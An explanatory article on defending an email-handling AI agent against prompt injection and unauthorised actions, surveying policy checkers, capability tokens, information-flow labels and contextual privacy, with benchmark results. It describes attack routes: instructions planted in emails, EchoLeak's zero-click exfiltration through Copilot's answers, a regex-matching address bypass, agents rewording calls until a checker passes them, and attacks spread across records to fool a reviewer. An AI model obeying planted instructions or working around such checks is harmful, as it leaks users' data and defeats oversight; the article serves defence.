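4. A program compares the call with the policy, without using a model. If the call passes, it runs. If not, the agent receives the written reason and can propose something else. After ten failures, it gives up.

The model that writes the policy never reads Alice's mail, so an instruction hidden in a message cannot loosen the policy. The agent may follow such an instruction, but the checker still compares the resulting call with the policy.

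The developer has to decide how much context to trust. An email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, so showing addresses to the policy-writing model carries some risk. But showing it the address of Alice's team lets it restrict the agent to that address instead of allowing mail to the whole company.

### The policy for Alice's request

Tsai and Bagdasarian print two entries from the policy that Conseca wrote for Alice's request.

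| Operation | Allowed? | Conditions on the arguments | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Yes | The sender matches `alice`, the recipient matches `.*@work\.com` and the subject matches `.*urgent.*` | Alice is the sender, recipients must be on the list of work users, and the replies are urgent |
| `delete_email` | No | None | The task involves no deletion |

The conditions are regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. Tsai and Bagdasarian's conference slides show this form of the recipient pattern in a policy for a similar request. The policy applies each pattern with Python's `re.search`, which accepts a text if any part of it matches. Checking some possible messages from Alice by hand shows what the policy would do.

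| Recipient | Subject | Policy's decision | What Alice would probably want |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bob@work.com` | Re: urgent: server down | Allow | Allow |
| `bob@work.com` | Re: Server down | Refuse | Allow |
| `bob@work.com` | Re: URGENT: server down | Refuse | Allow |
| `bob@work.com` | Not urgent: lunch | Allow | Refuse |
| `eve@work.com.example.net` | The urgent figures | Allow | Refuse |

The last address belongs to another domain, `example.net`, but contains the text `@work.com`, so it matches. An attacker who controls a domain can easily create such an address. Requiring the whole address to match `[^@,\s]+@work\.com` would exclude it. Listing the permitted addresses, which the model had in its trusted context, would be safer still. The model wrote in its reason that the recipient must be on that list, but its pattern accepts people who aren't. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts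 to check that the reasons match the conditions.

The subject condition blocks legitimate replies because people often write about urgent matters without using the word "urgent", or write it in capitals. It also provides little protection because the agent writes the subject. When the checker refuses a reply, it returns the reason, which is that the subject must contain "urgent". The agent can then add the word and try again, whether or not the message was urgent.

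The policy sets no condition on the body of the message, so the agent could paste a contract into a reply to Bob. It could also send him the same reply ten times, because the checker looks at each call separately.

Some of these mistakes are easy to avoid. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest replacing regular expressions with a simpler language, in which a rule could specify how an address must end. This would help with rules about addresses, but not with rules about urgency.

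### The first test of Conseca

Tsai and Bagdasarian gave their agent 20 tasks involving files and email, such as backing up important files or sending Bob a document about goals for the year. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and attempted each task five times under each of four policies.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked the inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
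| None | 14.0 | No |
| Permissive: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Restrictive: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The zero was inevitable because every task required the agent to change something. The useful comparison is between Conseca and the permissive policy, a fixed ban on deletion. They differed by only one completed task over 100 attempts, so writing a policy for each task barely reduced the number completed.

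The last column refers to the planted request to forward emails about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably asked for it. This is encouraging, but it is one attack, and the accounts of it differ. The paper gives the destination as an employee's address at the company, while the slides list an unknown "attacker" address.

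The policy printed for Alice's request would not have blocked forwarding to the employee's address, because the sender would be Alice, the recipient would be at `work.com`, and a forwarded message about an urgent vulnerability might well have "urgent" in its subject.

One of the 20 tasks was nearly the same as Alice's request, but also required filing the messages in folders. The agent failed most attempts at this task under every policy, and even with no policy, because the task needed more than 100 actions. The test therefore can't show whether Conseca would let an agent finish Alice's work. Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary and say that a full evaluation would need data from real use.

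Google has since added the idea to Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. In July 2026, the agent's settings included a "context-aware security checker", off by default, that uses a model to write policies from the user's prompt. According to its description, the model also enforces the policies, whereas the prototype used an ordinary program to enforce them.

### Limits that depend on earlier steps

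Conseca cannot limit Alice's agent to one reply per message, because whether a reply is allowed depends on which replies the agent has already sent. Tsai and Bagdasarian recognise this problem, noting that flooding an inbox is harmful even though sending one email is not.

Programmers often write rules of this kind for their agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2027), in *FAVA*, examined the instruction files for coding agents in GitHub software projects. In 90% of the projects, the files contained rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests. More than 40% contained conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official source. The researchers do not say how many projects they examined, and programmers may not want the same limits as office workers. Still, the figures suggest that a checker without memory would miss many of the limits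 people set.

A checker with memory can't enforce every rule either. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), Fred Schneider of Cornell University worked out which rules a checker can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before it breaks a rule. He treats a run as a sequence of steps, σ, and writes σ[..*i*] for its first *i* steps. The checker can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold.

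- It can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- If a partial run τ breaks the rule, so does every run that begins with τ. Nothing that happens later can repair the violation.
- If a run σ breaks the rule, there is some *i* for which σ[..*i*] already breaks it. The violation therefore occurs at a definite step.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. Here is how Schneider's conditions apply to several limits Alice might want.

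| Limit | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | Yes | The first deletion breaks the rule |
| Send at most one reply to each message | Yes, with memory | The second reply breaks the rule |
| Answer every urgent message | No | An agent that has not answered yet may still do so |
| Answer every urgent message within an hour | No | The violation has a definite moment, but the checker cannot stop the clock |
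| Let nothing from Alice's medical mail influence a reply | Not exactly | The checker would have to know what the agent would have written without that mail |

The checker can't enforce the fourth limit, even though it is a safety property, because stopping the agent doesn't prevent the hour from passing. The last limit fails the first condition because a single run doesn't show whether information has flowed from the medical mail into a reply. That depends partly on how the reply would have differed if the mail had been different.

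A checker can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one Alice wants. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send anything after it has read a file. The checker needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks all sending in the second. If the file is Alice's mailbox, this keeps her medical mail private, but it also prevents the agent from answering anyone. Rules that track where each piece of data came from can be less restrictive.

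Schneider also warns that a formal rule is only as good as its definitions. The rule against sending works only if the checker recognises every way to send a message, and some of these may be hard to find. An agent in Alice's mailbox might also disclose information by inviting someone to a meeting or sharing a file, which a rule about `send_email` would miss.

### Counting replies with a Petri net

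Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) built ToolFence, whose checker does keep a memory. The memory is stored in a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places through transitions. A transition takes tokens from some places and puts tokens in others, and it can occur only if the tokens it takes are there.

Suppose Alice's agent may send one reply to each of two messages, numbered 4071 and 4072. The net has two places, "reply allowed" and "reply sent". At the start, "reply allowed" holds one token for each message. Sending a reply moves that message's token to "reply sent".

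| Proposed call | Decision | Tokens left in "reply allowed" | Tokens in "reply sent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 4071, 4072 | None |
| Reply to 4071 | Allow | 4072 | 4071 |
| Reply to 4071 again | Refuse | 4072 | 4071 |
| Reply to 4072 | Allow | None | 4071, 4072 |

The tokens in an ordinary Petri net are identical. ToolFence uses a coloured Petri net, whose tokens carry data. Here they carry a message number, and they can also carry other data, such as the permitted recipient. ToolFence also gives each transition a guard, a condition that must hold before the transition can occur. For this reply, the guard might require the recipient to match the address on the token.

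ToolFence reserves the token before it makes the call. If the call succeeds, the token is used up, and if the call definitely failed, the agent can use the token again. If the mail service never responds, the reply may have gone out, so ToolFence keeps the token reserved until someone or something establishes what happened. This prevents an agent that assumes a timeout means failure from sending the reply twice.

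### How ToolFence turns a request into capabilities

In ToolFence, a capability is permission to use one tool under stated conditions. As in Conseca, an isolated model writes the capabilities from the user's request and a trusted description of the tools, before the agent reads anything untrusted. Each capability specifies a tool, the kind of effect it has, a limit on the number of calls, and one of three kinds of rule for each argument.

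- A sensitive argument must have the exact value that the user stated or that a trusted record contains.
- A derived argument must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool, during the same session.
- A free argument can have any value.

In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay. The capability covers one call to `send_money`, with the recipient and amount fixed. If a malicious tool result leads the agent to pay Mallory instead, the call uses the right tool and amount, but the checker refuses it because the recipient doesn't match. Tool results can supply data but cannot create a token that authorises a payment.

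A manifest that the developer controls sets the type of effect and whether a capability is reusable. It overrides whatever the model writes for these fields, so the model can't declare a payment tool harmless.

For Alice's request, the model could make the recipient of a reply a derived argument, taken from the sender field of a message the agent has read. An attacker then couldn't have the reply sent to an address that appears only in the body of an email. He could still receive a reply by writing to Alice from his own address, and the policy would have to leave the text of that reply free.

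The budget is harder to set because the model has no count of Alice's urgent messages. A budget of ten would let the agent answer ten people, but it would also let the agent write to one person ten times. To get one token per message, as in the example above, ToolFence would have to add capabilities after the agent opens the mailbox.

When the agent proposes a call that no capability covers, ToolFence can send the proposal to a second isolated model, which checks whether the user's task requires the call. If the second model approves the call, ToolFence adds a capability with those exact arguments and a limited budget, and the agent has to propose the call again. ToolFence also stores the form of approved capabilities, without their values, so it can reuse the approvals in later sessions.

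### What ToolFence stopped

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four collections of attacks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the capabilities and reviewed additions to them. These are the results when the agent itself used Qwen3-max.

| Collection | How the attack reaches the agent | Attacks that succeeded, without → with ToolFence | Tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
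| AgentDojo | Through tool results | 21.2% → 0% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| ASB | Through tool results or stored memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
| MCPTox | Through tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 43.4% → 56.2% |
| AgentLAB | In pieces, across many records | 76.3% → 29.4% | 35.1% → 50.3% |

When there was no attack, ToolFence reduced the share of tasks this agent completed by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points. It also raised the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds on 200 AgentDojo cases.

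The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. Without the rules for arguments, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the reviewer, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence. So the first set of capabilities often left out something the task needed.

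A separate experiment measured how much each type of limit adds, using 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones. When a capability named only the tool, the checker allowed 89% of the unauthorised calls. Adding limits on the source of the arguments reduced this to 81%, limits on the stage of the work to 41%, and budgets to under 2%. The checker never refused a legitimate call. Memory looks more valuable here than it would in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately added calls made at the wrong stage and calls that repeated earlier actions. But a limit on tools alone would have allowed most of these calls, as would Google's and Microsoft's mail permissions.

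AgentLAB exposes the main weakness of ToolFence. Its attacks spread instructions over several records so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step in the task. Li and colleagues report that the reviewer may then approve a capability that is too broad. The first model is safe from this because it finishes before the agent reads anything, but the reviewer judges proposals that the attacker may already have shaped.

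### When the user changes the request

A user can also change her instructions while the agent is working. Suppose Alice has approved replies to Bob and to a client, and then tells the agent to offer the client Thursday instead of Wednesday. Her approval of the reply to Bob still holds, but the reply to the client needs a new one. One of the open questions Tsai and Bagdasarian list is when a policy should change.

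In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose recording what each approval depends on. Their graph has nodes for what the user has authorised, for facts from reliable sources, and for consequences derived from these. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. When a node changes, the system updates that node and everything that depends on it, and keeps the rest.

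In one of their examples, a user books flights for two passengers, A and B, and sets a price limit for each. She then changes the date of B's flight. The system discards the flight it had chosen for B but keeps everything about A. If the new flight costs $120 and B's limit is $100, it asks the user only whether to raise that limit. The system also asks for separate approval of some consequences. If a passenger pays a $348 fare with a $500 certificate that gives no change, it asks the user to accept the loss of $152.

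Wang and colleagues tested the system on 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks, with three models as agents. A separate instance of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the three, played the customer. Two model reviewers judged whether each change the agent made was authorised, and a person settled their disagreements. Across all models and tasks, the number of tasks with an unauthorised change fell from 75 without a checker to 8 with the system.

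They also ran Progent, whose model-written policies had blocked legitimate calls in Suresh and Gao's test of AgentCap. With Progent, 45 tasks included an unauthorised change. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed without such a change.

| Agent's model and tasks | No checker | Progent | Authorization Closure Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, airline | 60.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
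| GPT-5.6-Terra, airline | 50.0% | 48.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, airline | 50.0% | 48.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, shop | 86.8% | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, shop | 59.6% | 48.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, shop | 78.1% | 54.4% | 82.5% |

In the shop tasks, Progent prevented some unauthorised changes, but it also stopped many agents from finishing legitimate work.

Wang and colleagues also measured the benefit of keeping old approvals, using recorded actions with constructed changes to the user's permissions or the facts. When the system could ask for up to four missing items, it completed 91.7% of cases safely. A version that cancelled every approval after each change completed only 37.5%, because it used up its questions on things the user had already settled.

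This approach requires developers to specify in advance which facts and approvals each operation needs. An airline can do this because a booking always has a passenger, a date and a price. Alice's company could do the same for meetings or invoices, but a request to deal with whatever is urgent has no fixed set of parts.

### The boundary is still a guess

The strongest objection to Conseca and ToolFence is that a model still has to guess the intended boundary. If the guess is wrong, the checker will reliably enforce the wrong limit. The policy-writing model may also misread Alice's request in the same way as the agent, since both are language models working from the same sentence.

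Even an imperfect guess is useful if the model makes it early and writes it down. The model writes the policy before the agent reads strangers' emails, while the agent makes its decisions after reading them. The policy also can't disappear from the model's context, as Summer Yue's instruction did. A ban on deletion is easy to infer from Alice's request, and once it is in the policy, the agent can't undo it by getting confused later. Someone can also read the policy and find its mistakes, as with the address pattern above.

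The quality of the guesses is a more serious problem. Yan and colleagues found that models asked to write file permissions often left out necessary files and included unnecessary ones. FAVA also made mistakes. It uses a model to turn instructions into a graph of data, actions and conditions, and then a solver (a program for logical problems) to decide whether an action breaks a rule. Zhang and colleagues report that it decided correctly in 90.5% of 801 cases.

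That figure combines two kinds of case with very different results. In 225 cases, the test supplied structured or labelled information, and FAVA made no mistakes. In the other 576, the model had to work out the limits mostly from ordinary text. There, FAVA blocked nearly everything it should have, but it allowed only 3 of 72 legitimate actions. These 576 cases came from two collections. A program that refused every action would have scored 92.6% on one of them, where FAVA scored 90.8%, and would have tied with FAVA on the other.

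Part of this was deliberate, because FAVA blocks anything the model labels sensitive or ambiguous, even if the solver finds no violation. But the model also made plain errors. It misclassified an apology that quoted an offensive remark as new abuse, and it missed one project's testing rules altogether. Zhang and colleagues conclude that future work should improve the translation from text and leave the solver as it is.

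If a policy is too narrow, Alice sees that Bob never got his answer and complains. A policy that is too broad does no harm until the agent makes a mistake or someone attacks it. A developer who adjusts the system in response to complaints will therefore tend to make its policies broader.

### "Do what my manager's email asks"

Alice might give the agent this instruction. Her request contains almost nothing from which to write a policy, because she has left the content of the task to someone else. Tsai and Bagdasarian use nearly the same example to illustrate a fundamental limitation of Conseca. The policy-writing model can't predict the request in the email, and it can't read the email without being exposed to text that an attacker might have written.

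Suppose the manager wants the agent to move Thursday's review and send the budget to Tom. A strict policy would block both actions, but a policy broad enough to allow anything a manager might ask for would also allow much of what an attacker might ask for. This is why the forwarding test had one exception.

ToolFence can postpone part of the decision until the agent has read the email and proposed sending the budget to Tom. The reviewer then decides whether the task requires this. But if the reviewer sees only Alice's sentence and the proposed call, it can't check whether the manager asked for the budget. If it also reads the email, it is exposed to the same text as the agent.

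Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest asking the user or cleaning up tool output before the policy-writing model sees it. A company could also decide in advance what a manager's email may authorise. For example, the agent could change meetings and write to colleagues on the manager's instructions, but would need Alice's approval to pay anyone or send a file outside the company. This resembles the rule David C recommends, because the agent's privileges would be reduced to what the manager is entitled to ask for. The mail server would have to verify that the message came from the manager's account.

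Even then, the manager might forward a supplier's email with the note "please deal with this". The supplier's text would pass a check on the sender because the message really did come from the manager. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in ToolFence. In their experiment on limits, all five unauthorised calls that ToolFence still allowed came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The checker allowed the payment because the number came from the right source.

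## EchoLeak, CaMeL and rules on where data may go

In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak the company's data. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began with an email to an employee containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with company documents. The model then followed the instructions and put sensitive information into its answer, in a form that made the employee's browser send it to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft had a filter for malicious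 instructions and several restrictions on outside content, but Aim Labs found a way around each one.

Copilot read only what the employee was permitted to read. It sent no mail, so withholding `Mail.Send` would not have helped. The data left when the browser displayed Copilot's answer, and no permission covered where the browser could send it. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack.

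Microsoft finished a patch in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published its findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak therefore shows what such an attack can do, but it is not evidence of actual harm.

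The patch closed one route. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak another case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for a system that combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. An agent that answers Alice's mail needs all three.

### Company and outside

Permission to read covers a source and permission to send covers a destination, but neither limits which data may go where. Suppose Alice's agent can read a client's messages and the company's internal price calculations, and can write to colleagues and to the client. These permissions don't stop it from sending the price calculations to the client.

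| Information | To a colleague | To the client |
|---|---|---|
| The client's own messages | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Internal price calculations | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

Alice would accept three of these four flows. Removing access to the calculations would block both flows in the second row, and removing permission to write to the client would block both in the second column. To block only the unacceptable flow, from the calculations to the client, she needs a rule that covers both the source and the recipient.

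An information-flow rule attaches a label to data and checks the label before the data is sent. In the simplest version, information labelled `outside` may go to anyone, while information labelled `company` may go only to colleagues. Anything the agent makes from several pieces of information gets the strictest of their labels. A reply based on the client's message and the price calculations is therefore labelled `company`, and the checker blocks it from going to the client, whether the agent made a mistake or followed a malicious instruction.

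More detailed labels list the people who may read each item. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write ℓ(*x*) for the label of *x*. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*),

where ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as strict as either. For lists of readers, this means keeping only the people on both lists. If Alice, Bob and Tom may read one document, and Alice, Bob and the client may read another, only Alice and Bob may read a summary of both. The agent may send an item to a set of recipients *R* only if every member of *R* is on the item's list.

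While the first kind of label protects confidentiality, a second kind protects integrity by recording whether data is trustworthy. Alice's request is trusted, a stranger's email is untrusted, and anything made from both is untrusted. A rule can then stop untrusted data from determining where a payment goes, as AgentCap's rule does.

A confidentiality rule could have stopped EchoLeak, but only if Copilot's designers had treated loading outside content in an answer as sending data.

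### How CaMeL keeps track of labels

Labels are hard to apply to a language model's output because any word it writes may depend on anything it has read. The safe assumption is that the output carries the strictest label on any of the input. An agent that had read one confidential document and one stranger's email would then be allowed to take almost no actions.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) avoids this by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

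1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables, which the planning model never sees.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a name or an email address.
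4. Each value carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the operation, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

A plan for Alice's request might look like this, where `ask_reader` calls the second model:

```
for message in get_unread_emails():
    if ask_reader("Is this about work?", message) == "yes":
        if ask_reader("Is this urgent?", message) == "yes":
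            text = ask_reader("Write a reply.", message)
            send_email(message.sender, text)
```

Suppose the mailbox includes the message from Tsai and Bagdasarian's test that contains a request to forward emails about security vulnerabilities. The planning model never receives this message, and the plan has no step for forwarding. The second model processes the message but has no tools and, in this plan, no access to any other message. At worst, it wrongly labels the message urgent and writes a bad reply to the sender.

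That reply could still do harm. A supplier's email might cause the second model to write that Alice accepts a higher price. The reply would contain nothing confidential, so a rule about where data may go would allow it.

The plan above also produces rather poor replies, because the second model knows only the message it is answering. Suppose the planning model expects questions about prices and adds the internal calculations, which Alice, Bob and Tom may read. Suppose also that the policy allows a reply only if its recipient may read everything that went into it.

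| Sender of the message | Reply based on | People who may read the reply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | His message | Alice, Bob | Allow |
| The client | The client's message | Alice, the client | Allow |
| Bob | His message and the calculations | Alice, Bob | Allow |
| The client | The client's message and the calculations | Alice | Refuse |

The last decision protects the calculations even if the reply mentions only a final price that Alice would have been happy to quote. The label records that the calculations were used to produce the reply, but not how much of them a reader could work out from it.

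Labels are also needed because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan is to find Bob's address in a channel's messages and tell him about a meeting. Someone who can post in the channel might get the second model to return a different address. The interpreter would then follow the plan exactly and write to the wrong person, unless the policy blocked addresses from untrusted sources. As with AgentCap, Alice's policy would have to make an exception for people who write to her.

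Because the whole plan is available in advance, Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, can also check every path through it before any tool runs. It can require that any incident ticket the agent opens is eventually closed, which a checker that only watches a run can't enforce. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planning model, which can then repair the plan.

### What CaMeL achieved on AgentDojo

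AgentDojo, one of the collections used to test AgentCap and ToolFence, simulates an office worker's accounts. After each run, a program inspects the accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's action succeeded.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67% and attributes many of the failures to the system treating all untrusted data as equally risky. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) saw the system as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

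A later test was less favourable to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks (30%). SecureClaw itself, a competing system, let 4 attacks through and completed 59 of the tasks. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison. CaMeL's results are also sensitive to how testers set it up. Its planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing that output, so it needs to know the format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't give the formats, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL could not complete a reasonable share of tasks without them. The gap between 67% and 30% may therefore reflect the set-up as much as the design.

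Blocking every attack is valuable because training alone hasn't achieved it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a competition with 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 leading models. Every model sometimes followed the planted instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at the lowest rate, a stranger who sends hundreds of emails would probably succeed at least once.

### When the next step depends on the mail

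CaMeL's plan can contain branches, but the planning model must write every step in advance. That rules out "do what my manager's email asks", the request that Conseca also couldn't handle.

FIDES, a system by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, also hides untrusted text from the planning model, but lets the model open it when necessary. After that, the system treats all the model's later decisions as untrusted. The agent can still read and summarise, but the checker may refuse consequential actions unless a person approves them.

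Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES with a planner called Prudentia, which takes the rules into account so it can avoid opening text unnecessarily. Before opening a piece of text, it can also prompt the user to endorse it, meaning to vouch for it. If a manager's email lists ten jobs, Alice can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if she overlooks a malicious instruction in it, the agent will treat that instruction as trusted.

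Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo with GPT-5. The last column shows the total number of approvals and endorsements across all the tasks an agent completed, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Tasks completed without asking anyone | Tasks completed with unlimited requests | Requests to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
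| The same agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests overstated how much labels limit an agent, because the tests compared a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that could do anything. Companies that worry about attacks make an agent ask for approval before it acts, and labels let it do more by itself than that practice does. The argument is convincing for companies that require approval. However, the figures come from runs without attacks and assume that users approve whatever the task needs. The guarantee against attacks also depends on correct labels and on users who refuse malicious actions.

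Prudentia's results contrast with those of SPA (Girrens and Wang, 2026), which makes the planning model write a complete plan in one attempt. In their test, SPA blocked every AgentDojo attack, but turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from the rule that untrusted data may not influence important actions, because many legitimate tasks depend on such data. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent needs the account number on it, which an outsider wrote.

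SPA also keeps labels on stored data. In one of Girrens and Wang's examples, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The account number is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday, even though it now comes from the agent's memory.

Labels can also disappear when a value becomes part of a conversation. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) see this as a gap in systems like CaMeL. Their system, TACIT, keeps confidential text in a sealed container. The agent writes code to process the contents, and a compiler rejects any code that could send them anywhere. The user can read the result, but the agent sees only a row of asterisks. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secrets appeared in the agent's output. Without the container, secrets appeared in 2 trials with one model and 11 with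 the other.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach and postpones the difficult decisions. It runs the agent in an isolated environment and checks every file change and network request that leaves it. Its policy allows some actions and refuses others. When the policy does neither, KAIROS holds the action back while the agent continues, if the agent doesn't need the result yet. A second model later judges the action in light of what the agent did next. For Alice, KAIROS might hold back a reply while the agent works through the rest of her mail.

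On AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. When KAIROS refused everything the policy couldn't settle instead of using the judging model, it stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks.

The judging model decides only the cases that the policy leaves open, but it can be fooled because it reads untrusted text. KAIROS also loses track of data if the agent disguises it, for example by encoding it. Finally, KAIROS doesn't check the agent's answers to the user, where EchoLeak hid the data.

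Labels are now available outside research. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that the company had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers, in May 2026. The released version labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private.

### Which flows are appropriate

Information can also reach the wrong person inside a company, as Shane Mac's bank balances did. Suppose Bob urgently asks whether Alice can come to Thursday's review. Her calendar shows a cardiologist appointment at that time, and the agent tells Bob about it. A rule that keeps data inside the company would allow this reply, but Alice would probably be upset.

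Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a more precise way to describe the problem. It defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of its context, rather than as secrecy. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) lists five features of a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the condition under which it may pass. Here is how they apply to the reply to Bob and two alternatives.

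| Feature | The agent's reply | A better reply | A note about sick leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alice, through her agent | Alice, through her agent | Alice, through her agent |
| Recipient | Bob | Bob | The personnel officer |
| Subject | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Type of information | Her medical appointment | Whether she is free | Her medical appointment |
| Condition | Bob needs to arrange a meeting | Bob needs to arrange a meeting | Alice has asked for leave, and the officer must keep the reason confidential |
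| Appropriate? | No | Yes | Yes |

The first and third flows contain the same information and stay inside the company, so neither the information's type nor a `company` label can distinguish them. The problem is where the agent sends the information, not that it knows about the appointment. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a similar case in which an assistant learns health details while giving health advice and later uses them in an email to a colleague. The assistant obtained the details legitimately but shouldn't have moved them into a work message.

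*PrivacyFlow* (2026) identifies three common ways an agent's message violates such norms. It may give more detail than the task needs, as the reply to Bob did. It may reach too many people, for instance if the agent explains Alice's absence in a calendar entry that her whole team can see. Or it may let the recipient infer a fact that it doesn't state. If the agent tells Bob that Alice can't have lunch on Thursday because she has to fast before an appointment, he may guess that the appointment is medical.

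A filter that looks for medical terms would probably miss the remark about fasting. A label on the calendar entry would catch it, because the label also applies to anything the agent derives from the entry. But it would also block "Alice is busy on Thursday", which comes from the same entry. A narrower read permission would work better. With Google Calendar's free-or-busy scope, the agent would see everything Bob needs to know without seeing the mention of the cardiologist.

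Contextual integrity can describe a rule but can't determine what the rule should be. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reviews two ways researchers have tried to find out, by translating laws into formal logic and by asking people to judge invented situations. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) objects that such methods produce fixed norms, whereas the theory requires a judgement about the roles and values involved in each situation. Laws don't always match what people consider right, and a survey of individual preferences may miss what a community has at stake.

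Agents make this harder because one request can involve several contexts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the relevant contexts and norms may be hard to identify in advance. When Alice asks for help with her urgent mail, she doesn't know that one of the replies will depend on her medical appointment.

### Who writes the flow rules

Still, a company can write some flow rules before it knows what anyone will ask an agent to do. For example, a rule that price calculations must not go to clients holds for nearly every request, so the company can write it once and test it carefully.

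Software can reliably create some labels from existing information, such as an email's sender and recipients or the list of people who may open a shared file. But the labels will repeat any mistakes in that information. If somebody has accidentally shared a salary file with the whole company, its label will allow the agent to send salaries to every employee.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by labelling whole tools and databases instead of individual values. Its system, SEAGENT, checks the path that information takes between them. SEAGENT blocked all the attacks in the paper's tests, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. But with a single label for the mail tool, it would apply the same rules to a message from Alice's doctor as to one from a client.

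CaMeL allows more precise rules but needs a separate policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies that nobody reviews as a whole. Girrens and Wang add that CaMeL's protection depends on every policy being correct and complete. SPA avoids this weakness by applying one general rule to every flow, but that rule caused most of its lost tasks.

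Tallam and Miller propose stricter checks for riskier actions. Reading public information would need only a basic check, and changing something in the user's own files might need a quick confirmation. Anything irreversible or visible to outsiders would need full checks and approval. This would help with many office tasks but not with Alice's, because sending email would need the strictest checks.

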